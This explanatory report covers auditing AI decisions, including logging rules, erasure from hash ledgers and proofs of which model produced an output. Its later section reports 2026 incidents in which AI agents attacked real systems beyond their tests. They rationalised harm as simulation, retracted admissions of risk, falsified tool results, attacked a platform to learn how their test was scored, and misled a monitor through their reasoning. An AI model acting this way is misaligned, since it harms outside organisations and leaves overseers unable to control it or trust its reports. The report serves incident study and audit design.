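A European Commission official and the blockchain researcher Roman Beck said in a 2023 interview that a ledger provides accountability but doesn't explain how a model reaches its decisions. The interview appeared in a crypto magazine, which is a weak source on neural networks, but the farm example leads to the same conclusion.

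Kulothungan also suggests storing an explanation, or a link to one, with each decision. If the bank records debt and late payments as the reasons on the day of the refusal, it can't give the court a different explanation a year later without contradicting its own ledger. The stored explanation might be unfaithful, but the auditor would know which claim to test.

She would also need to know that the recorded model produced the recorded score. An entry that names version 3 is only the bank's statement that it used version 3, and a hash of the weights doesn't prove that anyone ran them.

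### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor a system after its sale, and monitor how organisations operate it (activemind.legal, *Article 12*).

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls. Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires.

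For creditworthiness checks, these duties start on 2 December 2027, like the Act's other main duties for high-risk systems. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

None of the three articles requires a blockchain, hashes, an unchangeable log or a record of a network's internal states. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose product would benefit from a stricter rule, also say that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. A bank could therefore comply with an ordinary database, although it would have a harder time convincing a court that nobody had edited the entries.

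Logging inputs, outputs and versions may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and AI systems work together, for example when nobody is sure who is responsible for checking an output. If a loan officer had to approve the decision to refuse the woman a loan, a log with only the score and the final decision wouldn't show what he saw or whether he considered overruling the network. This is the paper's interpretation of Article 12, which courts don't have to accept.

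International guidance for AI agents goes further than the Act. Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 adopted auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and results, and also reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. Organisations that use agents should make the logs tamper-evident.

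This guidance isn't binding, and it overstates how far the law has gone. It says regulators are converging on tamper-evident logs, but Article 12, which it quotes, doesn't mention them. Neither the guidance nor the Act calls for internal states.

### Erasing data from a ledger that nobody can change

A permanent ledger can conflict with Article 17 of the GDPR, which lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, for instance when it no longer needs the data. Article 17 exempts data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so the bank can keep the woman's application while a legal duty or a lawsuit requires it, but perhaps not forever.

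If the bank deletes entry 1 from her ledger, nobody can recompute its hash, so the deletion looks like tampering. On a public blockchain, the bank couldn't delete the entry.

The usual solution is to put only a hash in the ledger and keep the application in an ordinary database. When the woman asks for erasure, the bank deletes the application and leaves the hash. Kulothungan would also delete any data that link her to the entry and cancel the digital key that identifies her. He concludes that nobody could then trace the entry back to her.

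That conclusion is too optimistic if the data are easy to guess, because, as Abak warns, people can test guesses against a hash. Suppose each of the woman's three inputs can take 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Then there are only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible applications, and anyone who knows the format can hash all of them almost instantly and see which one matches.

The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each application before hashing it, then deleting the number when it deletes the application. Without the number, there are far too many possibilities to try.

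Agent Flight Recorder can also encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. To erase an event, the bank would destroy its key and leave the unreadable data in place. But the program derives these keys from one key for the whole batch, so the bank can recreate a destroyed key as long as it has the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the bank must also destroy or replace the batch key, and they don't claim that even this would satisfy the GDPR in every case.

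Once the bank erases the application, the remaining hash shows that the bank recorded something by a certain date, but the auditor can no longer rerun the decision or test the reasons in the refusal letter. If the woman might still want to challenge the refusal, she should get a copy of her data before she asks the bank to erase it.

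## Proving which model produced a recorded output

An auditor can have an intact ledger and still not know which model made a decision. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies that run models for others could cheat by storing numbers with fewer digits to cut costs, retraining the model to favour certain answers, or adding secret instructions to the prompt. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a lender that keeps its model confidential could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, swap models for particular applicants, or change the model after an audit.

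To rule this out, the bank publishes a hash c of its weights W before it makes any decisions. For each decision, it then has to prove that

y = f(W, x, s) and H(W) = c

Here x is the application, y is the recorded output, f is the network's computation and H is the hash function. If the model samples its answer, s is the random seed. Four methods can support the claim:

| Method | Who needs the weights | What the auditor has to trust |
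|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The auditor | Her own computer and software |
| Fingerprint of internal states | The auditor | Her own computer, and that the bank recorded the fingerprint at the time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the bank | The cryptography, and the program that translates the network into equations |
| Signed report from secure hardware | Only the bank | The chip's manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to tampering |

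### Why reruns can differ

A rerun sounds conclusive. The auditor hashes the weights, compares the result with c, runs the application again and checks the score. But even with the right weights, application and seed, she may get slightly different numbers, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every step. The order of an addition can therefore change the result:

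(1e20 − 1e20) + 0.1 = 0.1

1e20 + (−1e20 + 0.1) = 0

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the second line, 0.1 is too small to change −1e20, so it disappears.

The order changes because GPUs, the chips that run most large models, split long sums into parts and calculate them at the same time. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. If the chip has only one request, it may save time by computing a + b and c + d simultaneously, then adding the results. If it has four requests, it can keep every part of the chip busy without splitting any sum, so it adds a, b, c and d in sequence. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, so other customers' requests can affect the last digits of the woman's result.

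In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changing batch sizes as the main reason language models give different answers under identical settings. The lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

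The lab replaced the addition routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. But a fixed order is rarely the fastest. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version and 42 seconds after some improvements.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order routines can reduce the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the output of a whole batch fell by 56% when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, so one customer can slow down everyone else. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay, but that figure comes from the product's developer.

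Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines and control the batch size instead. Their program processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy entries to the batch to keep its size constant while the model generates text. For 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with fixed-order routines and 32.6 with their method.

An auditor should still test software that a company describes as deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. In one test that closely matches an audit, the model writes an answer one token at a time, then a second run reads the finished text in one go, which is the quickest way to check a transcript. On Gemma3-4B, all four deterministic configurations failed, with the two runs producing identical next-token scores at between 3 and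 192 of 384 positions. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched at every position and the fourth matched at three. A mismatch can be as small as one digit and usually won't change the chosen token, but it rules out an exact comparison.

Qin and colleagues built a program, Vosti, that matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they used automated proof tools to verify most of its design. The guarantee covers only a fixed combination of model, number format, software and hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can significantly alter the answers, especially in reasoning models. An auditor who wants an exact match in three years may therefore need the same kind of chip the bank used.

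### Reruns within a tolerance

The auditor can also accept small differences and look for ones too large to come from rounding. *DiFR* (2025) does this by comparing each recorded token with what a trusted copy of the model predicts when given the same random seed.

Checking whether a model produced a recorded output is much more informative with the random seed than with probabilities alone. Suppose a language model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "refuse" if the number is below 0.90 and "approve" otherwise. Without the seed, a recorded "approve" proves little, because the model writes it in one run out of ten. If the seed shows that the number was 0.42, the model should have written "refuse", and rounding can't lower 0.90 to 0.42. If the number was 0.89999, rounding could explain either output.

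*DiFR* detects within 300 tokens that a model's weights have been compressed to four bits each. Its AUC is above 0.999, which means it almost always ranks a randomly chosen compressed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A one-token loan verdict provides far less evidence, so the auditor would have to check many decisions together.

### Fingerprints of internal states

Comparing internal states requires fewer tokens, but storing them takes a lot of space. An ordinary hash doesn't help, because a single rounding difference changes it completely. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC, a fingerprint that tolerates such differences:

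1. After every 32 tokens, the program takes the list of numbers from the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. With two bytes for each coefficient and two more for decoding, the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes.
3. The auditor runs the recorded text through the model in one go, finds the 128 largest numbers again and compares them with the fingerprint.
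4. She rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

In the researchers' tests, the threshold separated honest runs from altered ones by a wide margin. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28 mismatches, while runs with secretly altered prompts produced at least 67 and runs with a different model produced at least 125. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the fingerprints would take up about 81 kilobytes, roughly twice as much as the text. Creating them takes 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, and the check takes 81 milliseconds.

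Ong and colleagues say that the method may miss slight retraining or minor edits to the prompt, and that a model running with 8-bit numbers is hard to tell apart from one running with the usual 16-bit numbers. A more serious weakness is that a company could generate the text with a cheaper model and then run the recorded model on it only to create the fingerprints. A valid fingerprint therefore shows that the recorded model processed the text, but not that it generated it. Comparing the tokens as well, as *DiFR* does, could expose the substitution, because the recorded model would sometimes have picked different tokens.

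### Zero-knowledge proofs

Reruns and fingerprints don't help an auditor who isn't allowed to have the weights. The bank can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince her that it knows weights that match the published hash and produce the recorded score, without revealing anything else about them.

The bank's program first turns the network's computation into equations that use only whole numbers. One equation for the three-input network is A = 2.0 × debt + 1.0 × late payments − 1.0 × time in job. The program scales up every value so that none has decimals. If the bank used other weights or changed the score, at least one equation would be false.

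The auditor can't check the equations one by one without seeing the weights, so the program combines them. In simplified terms, it builds a polynomial that is zero everywhere if all the equations hold. If any equation is false, the polynomial is zero at no more than d points, where d is its degree. The auditor's program checks one point, chosen at random from p possible values after the bank has fixed the polynomial. Then

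chance of accepting a false claim ≤ d / p

With a degree of one million and p around 2^254, which is typical, the chance is less than 1 in 10^70.

Proofs for language models are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for versions of GPT-2. These took a long time for such small models, probably because they ran on 32 threads of an ordinary processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is mainly about proving how someone trained a model, and its times cover only some of the steps in a full proof.

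| Source | What the proof covered | Time to create it |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | A run of Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 16 tokens, GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 16 tokens, GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Part of the work for 512 tokens, 125 million weights | 15.7 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Part of the work for 512 tokens, 13 billion weights | 130.6 seconds |

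Checking a proof is much faster, taking 2.36 seconds for Llama-2-7B. Ong and colleagues report 803 seconds for the 13-billion-weight version, which is hard to reconcile with the 7B time and may be a mistake.

Even at 15.7 seconds each, proving a day's scores for Nubank's 100 million customers would take about 18,000 machines running all day, and Nubank's larger network has more than twice as many weights as the one in that test. But the bank doesn't need to prove every score if the ledger already fixes the weights, the application and the output. It can create a proof only when someone disputes a decision, provided it has kept the weights.

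Some designs reduce the waiting time. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and uses hashes of the internal states between layers to show that the proofs fit together, so many machines can work on the proofs at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a spot check. The bank commits to all the internal states in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the states and weights along one path through the network, which take about 12 milliseconds to check. If the auditor picks the path at random after the bank has committed, a dishonest bank risks being caught, but she could miss a small falsehood elsewhere in the network. A full zero-knowledge proof would also keep the revealed weights secret.

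### Signed reports from secure hardware

Some chips can produce signed evidence of which program they are running. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, and the chip keeps the program's memory separate from everything else on the machine. When the bank loads the network, the chip hashes the software, and the software hashes the weights. After the decision, the software adds the application and the score to a report that the chip signs. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the published ones.

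The chip runs the ordinary program without turning it into equations, so this method takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and is practical for large models. The auditor doesn't need the weights either, but she has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. If the bank keeps the machine in its own building, it could attack the chip physically and might extract the key. It could then sign reports about runs that never happened, and the signatures would look genuine. The auditor also has to know what the approved software does, because a program that replaces the score before signing the report would also have a valid hash.

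### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose the bank proves beyond doubt that version 3 returned 0.90 for the woman's application. The auditor now knows that the network refused her, but not which facts mattered. The two banks with identical logs could both provide this proof, although only one of them would approve her if she had no late payments.

The proof doesn't show that the application was accurate either. If someone had entered another customer's late payments, the bank could still prove that the network computed 0.90 from them.

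### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

A bank can, however, prove how it computed an explanation. Yadav and colleagues worried that a bank has a reason to give applicants an explanation they can't contest, since the real one might help them prove discrimination in court. In their system, ExpProof, the bank commits to its model's weights and to the settings of LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case. It then sends the applicant the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly.

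To prevent the bank from choosing convenient variants of the application, both sides contribute a random number, and the sum determines the variants. The proof covers the network's output on each of them and the fit of the linear model. Repeating the fit inside the proof would be slow, so the bank supplies the finished coefficients w and proves that they are nearly the best possible. If L(w) is the error that LIME tries to minimise, a related calculation gives a lower bound, G, that no choice of coefficients can beat:

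G ≤ smallest possible error ≤ L(w)

If L(w) − G is tiny, w must be close to optimal, and the applicant doesn't need to know how the bank found it.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets, two of them about credit, with 300 variants per explanation. Creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. But the networks had only two layers, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and rounding their weights to four decimal places for the proof lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

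Another version first finds the nearest application with the opposite decision and fits the linear model there. This helps when nearly all the variants around the applicant are refused, because ordinary LIME then has few approvals to compare with the refusals. The explanations were at least as faithful to the network as those from ordinary LIME, but proofs took an average of 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17.

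*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) applies the idea to images. In its design, landowners earn carbon credits on a blockchain if satellite photos show that their vegetation hasn't declined. A neural network compares the old and new photos, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that it ran correctly. If a landowner disputes the result, a jury receives a heat map of the areas that raised the network's score, with a proof that the program computed the map as specified.

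Esposito and colleagues tested the heat map on a network with only 463 weights. Computing the map took about 4 seconds of processor time, while combining the proofs behind it took 7,950 seconds and required a 35-gigabyte key. They calculate that a proof would save computation overall only with about 2,250 jurors or more, because the members of a smaller jury could each compute the map with less total work. That comparison assumes the jurors have access to the network. If its owner keeps it secret, they can't run it, and a proof may be worth the extra computation.

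The same test shows that a proof can be valid even when the model's answer is wrong. The new photo contained fewer plants than the old one, but the small network scored the pair at 0.604, above the 0.5 threshold for unchanged vegetation. The rounded version of the network used in the proof returned 0.599. The jury would have received a valid proof of this wrong result, along with a correctly computed heat map.

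### Why a correctly computed explanation can still be unfaithful

The proof shows that the explanation method was run correctly, but it doesn't fix the method's weaknesses. For the lender with two reasons to refuse, LIME's coefficients depend on how much weight distant variants get, and the lender could prove the result of any weighting. If the lender has to commit to a weighting in advance, it can't choose the one it prefers after the decision, but the linear model still describes the rule no more accurately.

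A bank could also train its network to deceive LIME. Yadav and colleagues warn that a biased model can produce innocent-looking explanations, and that their proofs would still pass. Suppose the network rejects applicants from one district. Many of the altered applications that LIME tests combine facts that no real applicant has, so the bank could train the network to score those applications by debt alone. LIME would then report debt as the main reason, and the proof would pass because every step of LIME's calculation was correct. Yadav and colleagues think the remedy is a proof of how the bank trained the network, the kind that *zkLLMPoT* is developing for language models.

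The auditor could more simply ask for proofs about altered applications. If the bank's letter says "With no late payments and half the debt, we would have approved you", the bank can prove that the weights behind the refusal also give that application a score of 0.48. This takes one extra proof, compared with ExpProof's 300 variants, and doesn't rely on a linear model that could misdescribe the network. The woman could check the claim herself without seeing the weights, so the bank could no longer cite trade secrecy as a reason to prevent her from testing its explanation. She should also be able to choose a change to test, such as a different district with everything else the same.

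## What investigators learned from the records of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations in three sets of incidents, and investigators had full transcripts of most of what the agents did. Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. At OpenAI, about 700 agents in a cybersecurity test jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project.

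### Two explanations from the same transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

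In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation after studying the same transcripts more closely. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about the harm they might cause. The company says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic is most concerned about a run in which Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. The researchers found only three cases where the model's reasoning clearly treated a tool result as a sign of the real internet. The model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real or simulated. At action 81, it wrote that a website's use of bot defences "smells like the REAL internet". At the next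 action, it wrote that attacking the real site would not be okay, then decided that the site was probably simulated.

The researchers then showed each tool result, without the rest of the transcript, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, compared with 1% in the original reasoning. (Three out of 1,881 actions would be 0.2%, so the percentages probably cover only some of the actions.)

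This comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among the results on which the original model took a position, it called fewer than 2% real. The copies also hadn't read that there was no internet access, and context can be a good reason to interpret evidence differently. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent results, the real internet is more likely, because the evidence favors it by 2^7 = 128 to 1 and the starting odds against it were only 99 to 1. The results aren't independent, though, if a simulation good enough to produce one of them would also produce the others.

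The gap between 79% and 1% shows that the context changed how Mythos 5 read the evidence, but not that every such reading was unreasonable. Anthropic has better evidence of bias in how the model handled its doubts. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and when security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. No evidence could change the model's conclusion if it took even signs of reality as signs of a good simulation.

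In another incident, an internal research model ran tests. It wrote about 50,000 tokens while deciding whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. During this period it judged 31% of the evidence to be real, while fresh copies of the model judged 66% to be real.

### Asking the model afterwards

To ask follow-up questions, the researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen action, inserted a human's question and recorded the model's answer. They did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

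Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, it did so in only about 15%, and later in almost none. The figure then jumped to about 40% right after a compaction, in which a program replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. The outside world hadn't changed at that moment, so the jump suggests that the answers depended heavily on the text the model was given.

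The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people. Another possibility is that the word "private" led the model to assume there was something to confess. Anthropic also found that more general questions often produced different answers from pointed ones.

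When Mythos 5 admitted a possible risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7% of these cases. In 56%, it retracted the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. The retraction contradicts the admission, so at least one of them isn't an honest report of what the model believed, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of its answers. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it didn't. Because the follow-up pointed to the problem, these answers show that the model could recognise the problem when prompted, but not that it had done so during the attack.

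### Resampling as a way to find causes

Resampling tests an explanation by changing the transcript and letting the model continue:

1. Choose an action to explain, and cut the transcript off shortly before it.
2. Run the model many times from that point and count how often it takes the action.
3. Edit one thing in the transcript, such as a tool result, and run the model as many times again.
4. Compare the two rates.

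effect of the edit = share of reruns with the action after the edit − share without the edit

This test is like changing a loan application and scoring it again, except that the auditor has to compare rates. She needs the model itself for both tests.

The Opus 4.7 case shows how well the method can work. From the transcript alone, the model might have continued because it doubted that the company was real or because it assumed it had permission. The researchers tested both possibilities:

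| Change to the transcript | Reruns that only read from the real site | Reruns that went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record shows that the business is years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| The site displays a notice that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibits access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on whether it attacked, while evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. Its assumption that it was authorised therefore explains why it attacked rather than stopped, and this explanation predicts what the model does when someone changes that assumption.

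All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 reruns for each row. The standard error of a rate p from n reruns is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 7 percentage points for a rate of 69%. The drop to 67% could therefore easily be chance, but the drop to 23% couldn't.

The results for Mythos 5 are the main reason to reject the July explanation. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have led to fewer attacks. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

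Mythos 5's beliefs still affected its behavior to some extent. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, in every rerun the model stopped trying to publish the package there, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it. Anthropic's first explanation did not account for the model's willingness to continue unless it was certain the host was live.

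Another cause was the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. The model's reasoning doesn't mention this cause, so nobody would have found it by reading the reasoning.

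Resampling can also show that good behaviour was lucky. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that the research model had ended its attack after realising that it was in an unrelated account. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

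1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 43%

But if the decisions are correlated, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The researchers then wrote the beginning of the research model's next piece of reasoning. When they wrote that the environment was real, the model backed off in every rerun, and when they wrote that it was simulated, the model never did. A neutral beginning raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so it is a better baseline than the unedited transcript.

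In another experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. Every time, the model then gave up within four turns of its target going down. The lack of an exit was therefore one cause of the attack, and the test's designers could remove that cause without knowing anything about the network's internal states. In the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model tried to abort its task eight times, but a software fault prevented it.

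Resampling also has weaknesses. The edits may look artificial. In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool results, so the situation drifted from the original. The harmful actions before the cut stayed in the transcript, and the model may simply have continued behaving the same way. Language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

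### Weak evidence from internal states

The researchers used two interpretability tools to check whether Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation. Natural language autoencoders describe internal states in words. The template lens indicates how strongly an internal state resembles the average state that precedes a given word, such as "perhaps", in ordinary text.

When Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The autoencoders' output described the environment as real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated in its reasoning. To interpret that rate, an auditor would need to know how often the autoencoders produce the same description when the environment really is simulated.

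The autoencoders also produced the description "building a justification for continuing" for some of the model's answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic notes that this may be harmless and only restate the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. Signs of rationalisation appeared reliably in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%). Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

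Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is hard to defend after July, when trusting the reasoning led to the wrong conclusion and the resampling experiments gave the clearest reason to revise that conclusion. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight its account of itself deserves.

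### No single root cause in training

None of these experiments explains why training produced models that would act this way. Anthropic investigated why training produced biased reasoning and didn't find a single root cause.

The researchers found milder versions of the behaviour in training. A classifier flagged biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had directly rewarded such reasoning. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model's output excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was a simulation. The setting was a simulation in those episodes, which may have made the model too likely to assume the same elsewhere.

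Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. The best evidence about the effect of training comes from an experiment after the incidents, in which researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of these tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale, where 1 is the least biased reasoning and 10 the most, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that likely contributed to the model's behaviour.

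Few outsiders could run this experiment, because it requires the training tasks and a saved copy of the model from the middle of training.

### Finding the incidents among millions of transcripts

Investigators can only explain an incident once they have found it. For its July report, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent that helped select them missed a set in which Claude also turned out to have had access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for outside investigators. They contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January.

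Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working eight hours a day would have needed more than 19,000 days to review them.

The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

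The same reasoning that misled people can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. AISI similarly found that an AI reviewer missed more violations when it could read the chain of thought.

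### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders come to its premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days there. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

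The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. Nobody could read all of this in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse it. The model produced well over a thousand pages.

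One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. It also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found no case where it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

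Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in at least 7% of them the agents had falsified some tool results. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

To measure how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor can use the same method wherever two systems record the same events separately, for example by checking a bank's decision log against the refusal letters the bank sent.

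Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and wanted a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds. They joined because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

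This account of the motives is plausible, and many transcripts support it, but the investigators couldn't test it the way Anthropic tested its own account. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and withdrawn from research use. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the agents from the moment they found the message board, with a solvable task or without messages from other agents, and count how many still joined. They had to rely on what the agents wrote, as Anthropic had in July.

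### The same model in a British test

In the AISI incident, investigators could run the model again. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that ten of 122 test runs with seven models involved unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model once judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", meaning the website that hosted the project it attacked, but it still appears to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test.

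Both organisations published further analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns when Anthropic restarted it from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The comparison helps to separate the effect of the situation from that of the model. If all four models had attacked about equally often, the situation would have been enough to explain the attack.

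AISI also told Mythos 5 explicitly that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, this didn't make the attacks less frequent, and the model sometimes stated that an attack would be harmful and carried it out anyway. In Anthropic's incident, one unambiguous line had stopped the model from publishing its package. The results don't contradict each other, because the wording, the target and the earlier actions all differed. But they show that a clear warning doesn't reliably stop Mythos 5, and that an explanation that holds for one transcript may fail for another from the same model.

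### The access auditors need

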